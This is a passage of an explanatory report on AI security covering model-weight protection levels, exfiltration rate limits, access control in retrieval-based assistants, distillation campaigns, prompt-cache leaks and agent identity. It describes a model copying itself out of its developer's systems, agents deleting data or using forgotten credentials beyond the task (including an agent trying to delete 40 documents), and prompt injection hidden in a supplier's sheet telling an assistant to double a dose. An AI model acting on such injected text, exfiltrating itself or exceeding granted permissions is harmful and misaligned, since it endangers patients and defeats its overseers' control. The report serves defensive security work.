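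Another measure is to reduce the number of people with access, which is an application of AC-6, the control on least privilege. Suppose each of *m* people has a chance *q* of leaking the weights in a given year, whether through bribery, blackmail or a stolen password. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If *q* is 0.1%, an invented figure, the result is about 18% for 200 people and 2% for 20. In practice the risks aren't independent, because one convincing email can fool several people in the same team. Cutting the number of people with access still helps, and it disrupts little work if most of the 200 never open the files.

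RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 also covers "permitted interfaces", which let people use the weights but make copying difficult. NIST's AC-4 control, which restricts where information may travel, has a similar purpose. Restricting an evaluator's access is simple, because she needs only the model's answers. A researcher studying a model's internals may need to see some of the weights. An interface that returned any weight on request would let her reconstruct the whole file, so the interface needs to limit how much each person can extract.

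### SL5: what a developer must start years ahead

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have also produced a first draft of a control set for the most demanding level. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains 43 controls from ten families of SP 800-53. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. They thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but this doesn't mean that either company endorses the text.

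SL5 has to stop much stronger attackers than SL3 but has only 43 controls to SL3's 262, because Thiergart and colleagues selected only SL5 requirements with long lead times, such as special buildings, new chips and vetted staff. They describe the result as a partial overlay. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems with secret information, which will bring in most of the usual controls. The current 43 include none from the families on audit logs or incident response, so a developer that adopted only these would have strong barriers to access but no requirement to record who accessed the weights.

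The aim is to let developers postpone the decision on whether to adopt SL5. The task force hopes that developers who start on the slow items now could, by 2028 or 2029, switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Three of the controls show why the preparation takes so long.

Control SC-7(21) calls for isolating important parts of a system. Thiergart and colleagues use it to create "Weight Enclaves" inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Anything that needs direct access to the most sensitive models, including training and inference, runs inside an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network cable may join it to another enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed software runs there, so engineers have to write and try out code interactively elsewhere in the isolated network, where experimental programs run in confined machines. The enclave's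 rooms follow construction rules for handling US intelligence secrets, with shielding against radio signals and double doors that admit one authorized person at a time. A developer can't easily add these features to a finished data centre.

AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain actions. For SL5, these are mainly operations on the protected models and their encryption keys, and one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearances. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a key *K* into two parts:

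*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂

The operation ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If *K*₁ is random, neither part reveals anything about *K* on its own, so neither custodian can decrypt the weights alone. The two can decrypt them together, so the choice of custodians matters a great deal. Thiergart and colleagues want interviews, a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and a new check every 13 months. They leave open whether private vetting, which can't draw on the records a government can search, can ever be good enough against a determined state.

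The third control, SA-4, covers what a buyer puts into its contracts. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that run only signed code and can block the host computer from their memory, whatever software the host runs. They point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the processor's protected environment for some of this, and researchers have broken that environment with physical attacks. A chip maker has to include such features before it sends the design to the factory, so a buyer needs to ask years ahead. The buyer also needs enough influence to get the chip maker to agree, which may be hard with so few suppliers. SA-4 also covers metal-shielded racks, which must reduce escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

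Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can reliably screen incoming data for hidden attacks, or whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify its buildings. They also class a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as a kind of insider, but leave specific defences to later versions. That omission matters because developers use their newest models internally before release. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, companies' security doesn't match the capabilities of their most advanced internal models, and such a model could itself become an insider threat.

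### How long a rate limit delays a thief

Thiergart and colleagues' most original use of the catalogue is for SC-7(10), the control on stopping information from leaving. They propose a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Weights are enormous and most answers are short, so a low limit can let answers through while making the weights impractically slow to send out, even if nobody detects the thief.

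For a model with *N* parameters stored in *b* bytes each, leaving through *k* connections that each carry *R* bits a second, the time needed is

*T* = 8*Nb* / (*kR*)

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Through one connection, the times are:

| Weights | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, two bytes each (2 TB) | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
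| The same model at half a byte each (0.5 TB) | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| The medicines company's model (140 GB) | 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| The same model at a quarter of the size (35 GB) | 28 seconds | 8 hours |

The slower connection means that a theft that could have been finished in a lunch break takes more than two weeks. This gives the security team time to notice the theft if it is monitoring for one.

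Compression weakens the limit considerably. A thief can convert the weights to lower precision before sending them, as developers often do before serving a model. The copy may be slightly worse but still valuable. A developer should therefore set its limit by the smallest useful version of the model, which for the trillion-parameter example could mean planning for a transfer of less than five days. Smaller models get even less protection. A limit of 10 megabits a second would hardly delay a thief who had a weekend to copy the medicines company's weights.

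The limit also has to apply to the total traffic through all exits, including those that engineers forget, such as maintenance or backup connections. If an enclave has ten exits, each limited to 10 megabits per second, a thief who uses them all can remove the full 2 terabytes in about 44 hours, and the compressed version in 11.

Other traffic on the connection helps the defender. If a thief uses only a tenth of the connection to avoid crowding out legitimate data, the theft takes 185 days instead of 18.5. By then the developer may have replaced the model with a better one.

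The limit must also leave enough bandwidth for legitimate use. At about four bytes per token, 10 megabits a second carries roughly 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,000 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. A public service with a million people reading at once would need about 1.6 gigabits a second, and at that rate 2 terabytes could be copied out in under three hours. Rate limits therefore suit internal research much better than a mass-market chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues apply theirs to a network with no public users, and suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

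A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the limit. A courier who takes 2 terabytes to another site once a day averages 185 megabits a second, more than 18 times the limit in the example. These disks need at least as much protection as the network, and two people should have to approve each disk.

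Encryption may not protect a lost disk forever. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. The agency has also warned that adversaries collect encrypted data hoping to read it later. Weights lose value as newer models appear, so encryption that delays an attacker by several years would still benefit the developer considerably.

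### What developers have promised

The three leading US developers have published security commitments that use different scales. Google DeepMind's is the easiest to compare because the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework referred to RAND's levels directly. They recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

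Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which the company first applied to a model in May 2025, aimed for strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups. Its scope excluded sophisticated insiders and states' targeted operations. That puts it close to RAND's SL3, although insiders are a central threat in RAND's definition of that level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had separate standards, High and Critical. It listed types of safeguard, such as access management and independent audits, but didn't specify which class of attacker they should stop, so readers can't confidently match those standards to RAND levels.

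None of these promises amounted to SL5, and current practice seems even lower. The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah notes that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither had fully reached SL3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

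Anthropic's admission is the strongest evidence because the company had an obvious reason not to make it. The unnamed sources' SL3 rating is harder to weigh without knowing what the assessors tested. If the rating is right, the companies are still working on a level that RAND thinks a developer can reach in a year.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, as eSecurity Planet reported that month in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the intrusion was and whether the researchers had followed the rules.

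The break-in to the business systems didn't expose the weights, which is mildly reassuring because separate systems are meant to prevent that. But this is little evidence of how the weights would fare against ten professionals with several months and $1 million, the kind of operation that SL3 has to withstand. Cathedral also said that it had reached internal messages, which can be valuable in their own right at an AI company.

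### Cost, slower research and fast followers

Critics can fairly object that SL5 is a lot of security for a commercial product. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate its cost, but shielded buildings, custom chips and a large vetting department will clearly be expensive. SL5 would make no sense for the medicines company, because no state is likely to spend $1 billion on stealing a model that answers questions about doses. A good implementation of SL2 or SL3 would be more than enough for that company.

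The case is different for a model that could help its thief cause widespread harm. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of theft by *p*, and a theft would cost the developer *L* and do harm worth *E* to other people. A developer that considers only its own interests will pay up to *pL* for the safeguard, but it is worth *p*(*L* + *E*) to society. When *E* is large, a developer can make a sensible business decision and still spend far too little. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should have to do much more. Rosen would like the government to help them with classified threat assessments and expert staff.

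Developers probably object most to slower research. Rosen acknowledges that isolating networks and restricting employees' access could slow model development. Under SL5, a researcher who wanted to change the code that runs directly on the weights would have to wait for testing and a signature. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the machines normally exchange corrections many times a minute and would have to send them by courier instead. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging them once a day, but call the idea speculative.

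Keeping the enclaves small and allowing quick experiments outside them reduces the problem. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this would save or lose, so claims on either side about whether SL5 would cripple research are untested.

Running a finished model securely is easier than developing one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that only answer requests and use one-way links called data diodes and components with mathematically verified designs. RAND thinks a developer could build one today with proven technology. Because such a site would have fixed software and very limited connections, RAND accepts that it wouldn't suit most customers and recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials.

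The task force's plan to prepare now and switch later avoids much of the slowdown in the meantime, but weights may be stolen before the switch, and switching won't recover them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page, predicts that on the present course developers probably won't have SL5 before AI can automate AI research, which is when the task force thinks they will need it most.

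The last objection is that theft hardly matters if rivals can soon build something as good. There is real evidence for this. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the computing needed for a language model to reach a given standard halved about every eight months. If that continued, the cost after *t* months would be

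*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × 2^(−*t*/8)

A model that cost $200 million in computing to train would cost $25 million to train two years later. Rivals can also train on a leading model's answers, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to do so.

This is a good reason not to guard a three-year-old model as if it were new. It is less persuasive for the newest model, because a thief gets the complete model at once, while a rival has to find the chips, data and people and then wait. Two years is a long time if the model can speed up AI research or help with attacks that defenders aren't ready for. An imitation trained on the model's answers may also lack some of its abilities.

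Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's framework for protecting model weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make a model cheaper to train or better at its work. They find 44 attack vectors and propose five levels of protection, parallel to RAND's. Rate limits don't protect these insights, because an insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. At the upper levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel, remote work and ordinary discussion, and they expect it to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does.

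A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That seems reasonable for a company whose methods are already widely known, but it would be a poor choice for one whose lead depends on a training technique nobody else has discovered.

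## Securing a deployed AI service

Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights, but a deployed service has to send data out to answer its users. The operator may know little about those users, and the model has often been given documents that some of them are not allowed to see.

### One request, from login to log

Suppose the medicines company also runs an assistant for its own staff, built on a hosted model. A clerk on the helpline asks whether a new drug is safe for children. Her request goes through six stages:

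1. Authentication: the clerk logs in, and the assistant passes on her identity along with its own.
2. Gateway: a server checks that she may use the assistant, screens the question and chooses a machine to answer it.
3. Retrieval: the assistant searches the company's documents for relevant passages. Supplying a model with such passages is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
4. Model: the model receives the company's standing instructions, the passages and the question, and writes an answer.
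5. Output checks: software looks for private details and compares any dose with the pharmacists' table.
6. Logging: the system records who asked, which passages it used and what it answered.

### The AI gateway

An ordinary API gateway checks a caller's credentials, counts requests and forwards each one to the right server. The AI gateway in Guo and Tomlinson's draft also inspects the contents of requests and answers. It counts tokens as well as requests, because a limit of 1,000 requests a day could mean 50,000 tokens of short questions or 100 million tokens of long documents. Its "guardrails" filter out sensitive information and check whether an answer is supported by the material supplied.

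These additions are needed because users rarely specify in a prompt exactly what they want to access. A request to fetch invoice 812 specifies an operation and an object, so a gateway can check whether the caller may have that invoice. But the answer to "What do we know about this drug?" could draw on any document in the company. For this reason, Guo and Tomlinson consider the usual checks on objects and functions often inadequate for AI services. Older weaknesses, such as faulty authentication and forgotten interfaces, are still among the main ones.

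Several SP 800-53 controls cover some of the gateway's functions. iasecref's *AI Gateway*, an undated online reference, places token limits under SC-5 (protection against denial of service) and checks on prompts under SI-10 (input validation). Its minimum standard is that no program calls a model directly. Without this rule, an engineer who left a test server open to the network would give people a way around every check.

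### Permission to ask and permission to know

The clerk's permission to use the assistant is a single triple, (clerk, ask, model). It does not establish which documents she may read. Let *A*(*s*) be the set of documents that subject *s* may read, and *M* the set that the model can draw on, from its training or from a search. If she can ask anything, her permission is safe only when

*M* ⊆ *A*(*s*)

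*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) applies this rule strictly to fine-tuned models, allowing a person to use one only if they may read all the data used to fine-tune it. If the medicines company fine-tuned one model on the licensed data of all 25 projects, perhaps nobody could use it. The company would do better to leave the restricted data out of training and have the assistant retrieve it when needed, because the system can then check permissions for each request, and the company can withdraw someone's access without retraining.

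The paper also recommends that the system check every participant in a conversation. When the assistant answers in a group chat, it may use only documents that all the participants can read, *A*(*s*₁) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*s*ₙ). This is safe but inconvenient, since adding one outside contractor could leave the assistant with almost no documents to use.

### Two employees and one question

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. The medicines company has the same problem when its clerk and a safety officer ask the same question about the new drug. The search scores each passage for relevance and passes the best two to the model:

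| Passage | Score | Clerk may read | Safety officer may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished report of liver damage in a children's trial | 0.91 | No | Yes |
| Staff guidance on children's doses | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| Public leaflet | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |

The safety officer's answer draws on the report and the guidance. The clerk's answer depends on where the company checks permissions.

If each passage carries a label listing who may read it, the search can skip the report and return the guidance and the leaflet. If the company instead filters the search results, the search returns the report and the guidance, the filter drops the report, and the model has only the guidance to work from. If the company filters only the finished answer, the model reads the report and may write that the drug is unsuitable for children because of recent liver findings. A filter might delete the liver findings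 but leave "unsuitable for children". No document the clerk is allowed to read contains that claim, so she can guess that a restricted one does.

Filtering before retrieval is more reliable because it only has to compare a label with a permission, and the model can't reveal a passage it never received. An answer filter has to recognize the secret even when it appears as a paraphrase, a translation or a changed recommendation. The clerk's properly filtered answer might still be dangerously out of date. Access control can't fix that, so the safety team would have to correct the staff guidance.

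Tests of filters that rely on a model's judgement support this preference. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, found a sharp divide between fixed permission checks and learned filters. One confidentiality filter's recall (the share of relevant cases it caught) fell to 74.35% when users left project names out of their questions. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses a language model to enforce role-based rules, reached 85% accuracy, which the paper acknowledges is too low for deployment. Better models will probably improve these figures, but a permission lookup doesn't need a model.

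If the company divides 10,000 documents into 40 passages each, a change of policy may mean rewriting 400,000 labels. Wrong labels also defeat the check, and *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels were randomly corrupted. Putting each class of document in a separate store gives stronger protection, but the number of stores can grow quickly because five groups of readers can form 31 combinations.

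*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that checking identity only before retrieval is no longer enough. It favours checking permissions again before the retrieved text reaches the model, and removing sensitive names from the passages. This supports adding a second check, but not dropping the first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines labels at the search stage, a second filter on the results and a separate store for the most restricted documents. None of these measures prevents an authorised user from sending an answer to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

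### Prompt injection as an access-control failure

A programmer can send a database its command and its data separately, so the database treats a customer's name as data even if it contains a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, but how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

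The company's policy lets two parties instruct the assistant: the company, through the standing instructions, and the employee who asks the question. In practice, anyone who can write a document that the assistant reads can instruct it too. A supplier might send a product sheet with an instruction to double the recommended dose, hidden in white text on a white page. The supplier has no account, but every permission check passes because the employee's login is genuine and she is allowed to read the sheet.

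Filtering before retrieval limits the harm. The hidden sentence can't make the model show the clerk the liver report, because the model doesn't have it. It could still make the model give her a false answer, or put details from her own documents into a web link that sends them to the attacker when she clicks it. The danger is greater if the assistant can also take actions such as sending email.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend context-aware access rules and checks on inputs and outputs, but concede that adequate access control is difficult for a model that must handle untrusted text. iasecref's *Edge AI Guardrail* treats every outside document, web page and email as untrusted and would quarantine suspicious ones for analysis. Such screening will miss some attacks, so the company should depend more on simple restrictions, such as limiting who may add documents to the collection and blocking links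 to unknown sites.

### Distillation through permitted queries

Every query in a distillation campaign can be one that a paying customer is allowed to send, and the developer objects only to the total number of queries and their purpose. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

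That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. If a provider allows *r* queries a day per account, an attacker with *k* accounts needs

*T* = *Q* / (*kr*)

days to collect *Q* answers. At 100 queries a day, 16 million answers would take one account 438 years but 24,000 accounts less than a week. Rate limits are therefore useful only if the provider also makes it hard to open many accounts. Banning accounts one at a time doesn't achieve this. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed in other customers' requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

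In September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its models. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests on July 24 and 25, an average of fewer than four each. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. They wanted the hidden reasoning the model produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says they broke no encryption and compromised no database.

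Their method exploited a gap in authorization. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, and the program returns the block with its next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators copied a block from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to decrypt it. The newest models tie each block to the conversation that produced it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*.

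Logs from many accounts can expose a distillation campaign that no single account's activity would reveal. In September, NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage that is out of proportion to the subscription. They also want developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, because the campaigns spread their requests across all three. China has rejected such allegations, and Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

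The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which makes the stolen data less valuable. This is a bad idea for a medical service, because if the medicines company wrongly suspected a hospital, it would deliberately send worse answers about patients' doses. Refusing the request openly would be much safer.

Developers have had more success in protecting hidden reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic cut the reasoning that distillers extract by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillers can still collect ordinary answers, but OpenAI found that exact reasoning generally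 taught another model more about cybersecurity than summaries did.

Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 10,000 in every 10 million. Since September 24 it has charged customers for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

A provider's checks cannot stop a distiller from buying records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have been buying such records.

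### Leaks between customers through shared caches

A shared service can leak data between customers through uncleared accelerator memory and through prompt caching. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's intermediate calculations for that text and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way, so the second answer begins sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

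Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. In the main test, a "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An "attacker" account at another organization then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the start of the response. For comparison, they timed prompts that nobody had sent before. They collected 250 timings of each kind and measured the largest gap between the two distributions:

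*D* = max over *t* of [*F*ₕᵢₜ(*t*) − *F*ₘᵢₛₛ(*t*)]

*F*(*t*) is the share of responses that had begun by time *t*. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests.

The researchers detected caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. One was OpenAI, which did this for a model that converts text into numbers for searching. The researchers notified the providers that October, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations.

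An attacker could confirm a guess this way but could not directly read another customer's prompt. Gu and colleagues found no practical way to extract prompts word by word, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token. They thought prompts that fill in personal details on a known template might be easier to attack, and a hospital's program could well send prompts like that. Their remedy is a separate cache for each user, which should preserve most of the speed gained from caching because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings.

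A reseller can undo this remedy. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three providers directly and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards its customers' requests to many models. No provider leaked between accounts when used directly, but all three did when OpenRouter sent the requests under its own credentials, because each provider then treated OpenRouter's customers as one. Groq's usage data showed cached text from another account in every test, and OpenAI's did in 4.8% of tests. The leak stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials. Fahey suggests that resellers pass on an identifier for each customer so that providers can separate their caches.

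Such identifiers would also help providers detect distillation, since a provider can't spot a suspicious customer among thousands who share one account. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required services that resell direct access to its models to get prior authorization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026).

### Logging and privacy

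According to Guo and Tomlinson, logging queries and answers is a key first step against distillation. Health and data protection laws restrict what a company may do with the patients' questions in those logs. The logs can also expose text to people whom the retrieval filter would block. If an answer to the safety officer quotes the liver report, the log will contain that passage, and an engineer who maintains the logs may be able to read it. Each log entry should therefore carry the strictest label of any document used in the answer.

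Account names, times and token counts reveal little about a patient and are enough to enforce rate limits or notice a sudden burst of new accounts, so a company could keep them much longer than the text of prompts. It could keep prompts longer if a filter has flagged them, and require a second person's approval before anyone reads any prompt.

But deleting text early makes investigations harder. The campaign against OpenAI began at a low volume on July 1, more than three weeks before the spike. OpenAI found a wider group of over 15,000 users from patterns in their prompts. A provider that deleted all text after seven days could not have searched the campaign's first two weeks for those patterns.

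A hospital may not want the company to keep any text, and confidential computing would let the hospital check that the serving program saves none. The company can reasonably agree if it knows the hospital and has a contract with it, because a verified identity makes up for some of the information lost by not keeping logs. It has more reason to keep the prompts of a new customer it can't identify. The drawback is that a patient who asks the public service about an illness would get less privacy than a hospital asking on a patient's behalf.

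## AI agents as users of cloud systems: identity, permissions and containment

The medicines company's assistant can search documents and write answers. If the company also lets it edit files, send email and run programs, it becomes an agent, and a mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. The agent is a subject in the company's access policy, and the company has to decide whose permissions the agent uses.

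### What changes when the subject is an agent

Nobody can list an AI agent's requests in advance, because the agent gets a goal and works out the steps itself. An administrator therefore cannot permit a fixed set of requests and refuse everything else, as they could for a payroll program that makes the same few requests every month. An agent also usually acts on behalf of a person, so its requests usually have two subjects, the agent and that person.

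An agent may also use any permission it holds, whether or not the task calls for it. Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, points out in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that an employee may have permission to do something and still recognize that it isn't part of the job. A company can't assume that an agent will make that distinction. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that an agent could delete entire datasets as a result, and that even an agent with narrow permissions may find forgotten credentials that give it more access.

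*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), describes most agent failures as "authority failures", in which the agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do, and blames whoever granted the access. FDD gives no count to support "most", but the idea is useful because a company can change permissions much more easily than it can change a model.

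Agents can also create further agents. If one agent starts three helpers, each helper starts three more, and this continues for four rounds, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents at work. FDD notes that the SP 800-53 catalogue assumes an organization can trace logged actions to particular actors, which is hard in such a crowd. A sensible rule is that a helper never gets more than its creator has:

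*P*(helper) ⊆ *P*(creator)

Each helper agent needs a record of its creator, so that the company can trace a bad action back to a person and cut off the whole group by revoking one grant of access.

### One task under three arrangements

Suppose the company's safety officer asks an agent to revise the staff guidance on children's doses to reflect the unpublished liver report. The agent needs to read two documents and write a draft, but it also tries to delete 40 older documents that contradict the new text.

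| | Officer's own login | Shared service account | Separate identity with delegated, expiring rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything she can, including her email | Whatever any user's task might need | Two documents and a drafts folder, until 6 p.m. |
| The deletion | Succeeds if she may delete files | Probably succeeds | Fails |
| What the log shows | The safety officer deleted 40 files | The document service deleted 40 files | Agent 31, acting for the safety officer, tried to delete 40 files |
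| Who is accountable | The officer, for something she may not have known about | The team that runs the account, with no record of who asked | The officer for the request, the agent's owner for its setup |

Lending the agent the officer's login is the quickest arrangement, and according to NIST it has become common. It undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't plausibly deny it. If the agent deleted something, the log would attribute the deletion to the officer. The company also can't cut off the agent without locking her out.

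A shared account separates the agent from the officer but does not distinguish between the people who use it. The account needs access to the liver report for the officer's tasks. If the helpline clerk then asks the agent to summarize recent findings, the storage system receives a request from the account and allows it, although the clerk is not allowed to read the report. Engineers call a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party a "confused deputy".

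Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the firm KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). He would give every agent its own identity. When it works for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both may do. If the company also limits the agent to the task, its permissions before the deadline are

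*P* = *A*(agent) ∩ *A*(person) ∩ *T*

where *A* is what each may do and *T* is what the task requires. After the deadline, *P* is empty. The officer might have access to 10,000 documents and the agent's role to 600, but the task needs only two of them and a place to save the draft.

Some agents work for the business as a whole rather than for one person, such as Thakker's example of an agent that sorts customer support tickets. It therefore runs under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only labels and routing. It still needs a human owner, or nobody will be responsible for the actions logged under its name. For an agent that changes computer infrastructure, Thakker separates proposing a change from applying it. The medicines company could do the same by letting its agent write guidance but not publish it.

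Time-limited access requires credentials that expire. A fixed API key works for anyone who obtains it, and NIST reports that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Thakker prefers a proxy that checks the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for one call and adds it to the outgoing request, so the agent never holds it. But a proxy that adds credentials to every request would also do so for a hijacked agent, so it needs its own list of permitted destinations and a separate identity for each agent behind it.

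The company might instead ask the officer to approve each step. If the agent asks 80 times in an afternoon, she'll probably start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they accept one. She could approve a plan at the start and be asked again only before a serious step, such as publication. An investigator could then treat her approval in the log as evidence that she had considered the decision.

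### NIST's two inquiries and the replies

NIST asked for public input on AI agents twice in early 2026. One of these was a request for information on securing agents, which its AI centre issued with a March 9 deadline. According to a commentary by TinyFish, the centre defined agents as systems whose autonomous actions affect the world outside them, and asked how to test whether an agent stays within its authorized scope.

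The other inquiry came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds demonstrations with commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Those standards include OAuth, which gives a program limited access on a user's behalf; SPIFFE, which gives programs verifiable names; and SCIM, which creates and removes identities across several systems. The concept paper suggests demonstrating agents in everyday office work, security analysis and software development. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

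Many of the questions in Booth and colleagues' concept paper have no settled answer. One is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another is what should happen when a user is allowed to see each of several data sources, but an agent combines them into something more sensitive.

The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Commenters in the two inquiries disagreed mainly about three things.

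Sources differ on whether existing access management is enough for AI agents. NIST wants to build on it. FDD broadly agrees that no new security philosophy is necessary, but wants specific changes to SP 800-53 and other documents, and interim advice for agencies that can't wait for the agent overlays. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, describes a gap between the detailed control people expect and what organizations have installed. Aegis Labs (2026) goes further. It argues that agents are a third kind of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and need their own authorization model, for which it has written specifications.

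Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. A reader who commented on NIST's blog post made this sceptical argument most clearly. The limitation is a poor reason to delay using the existing standards, because the medicines company could prevent the 40 deletions now with narrow, expiring permissions. No permission scheme, old or new, would stop the agent from writing a wrong dose in a draft it may edit, so a pharmacist or a program must check the doses.

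NIST began with agents inside organizations because an organization can control them. In *Re*, a response to the concept paper, astral100 (2026) asks NIST to include decentralized identifiers, which no single organization issues, so that agents can identify themselves on open networks. Starting with agents inside organizations is easier, but it leaves out a problem the company already has. A customer's agent may log in to the public service with the customer's password, and the company may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

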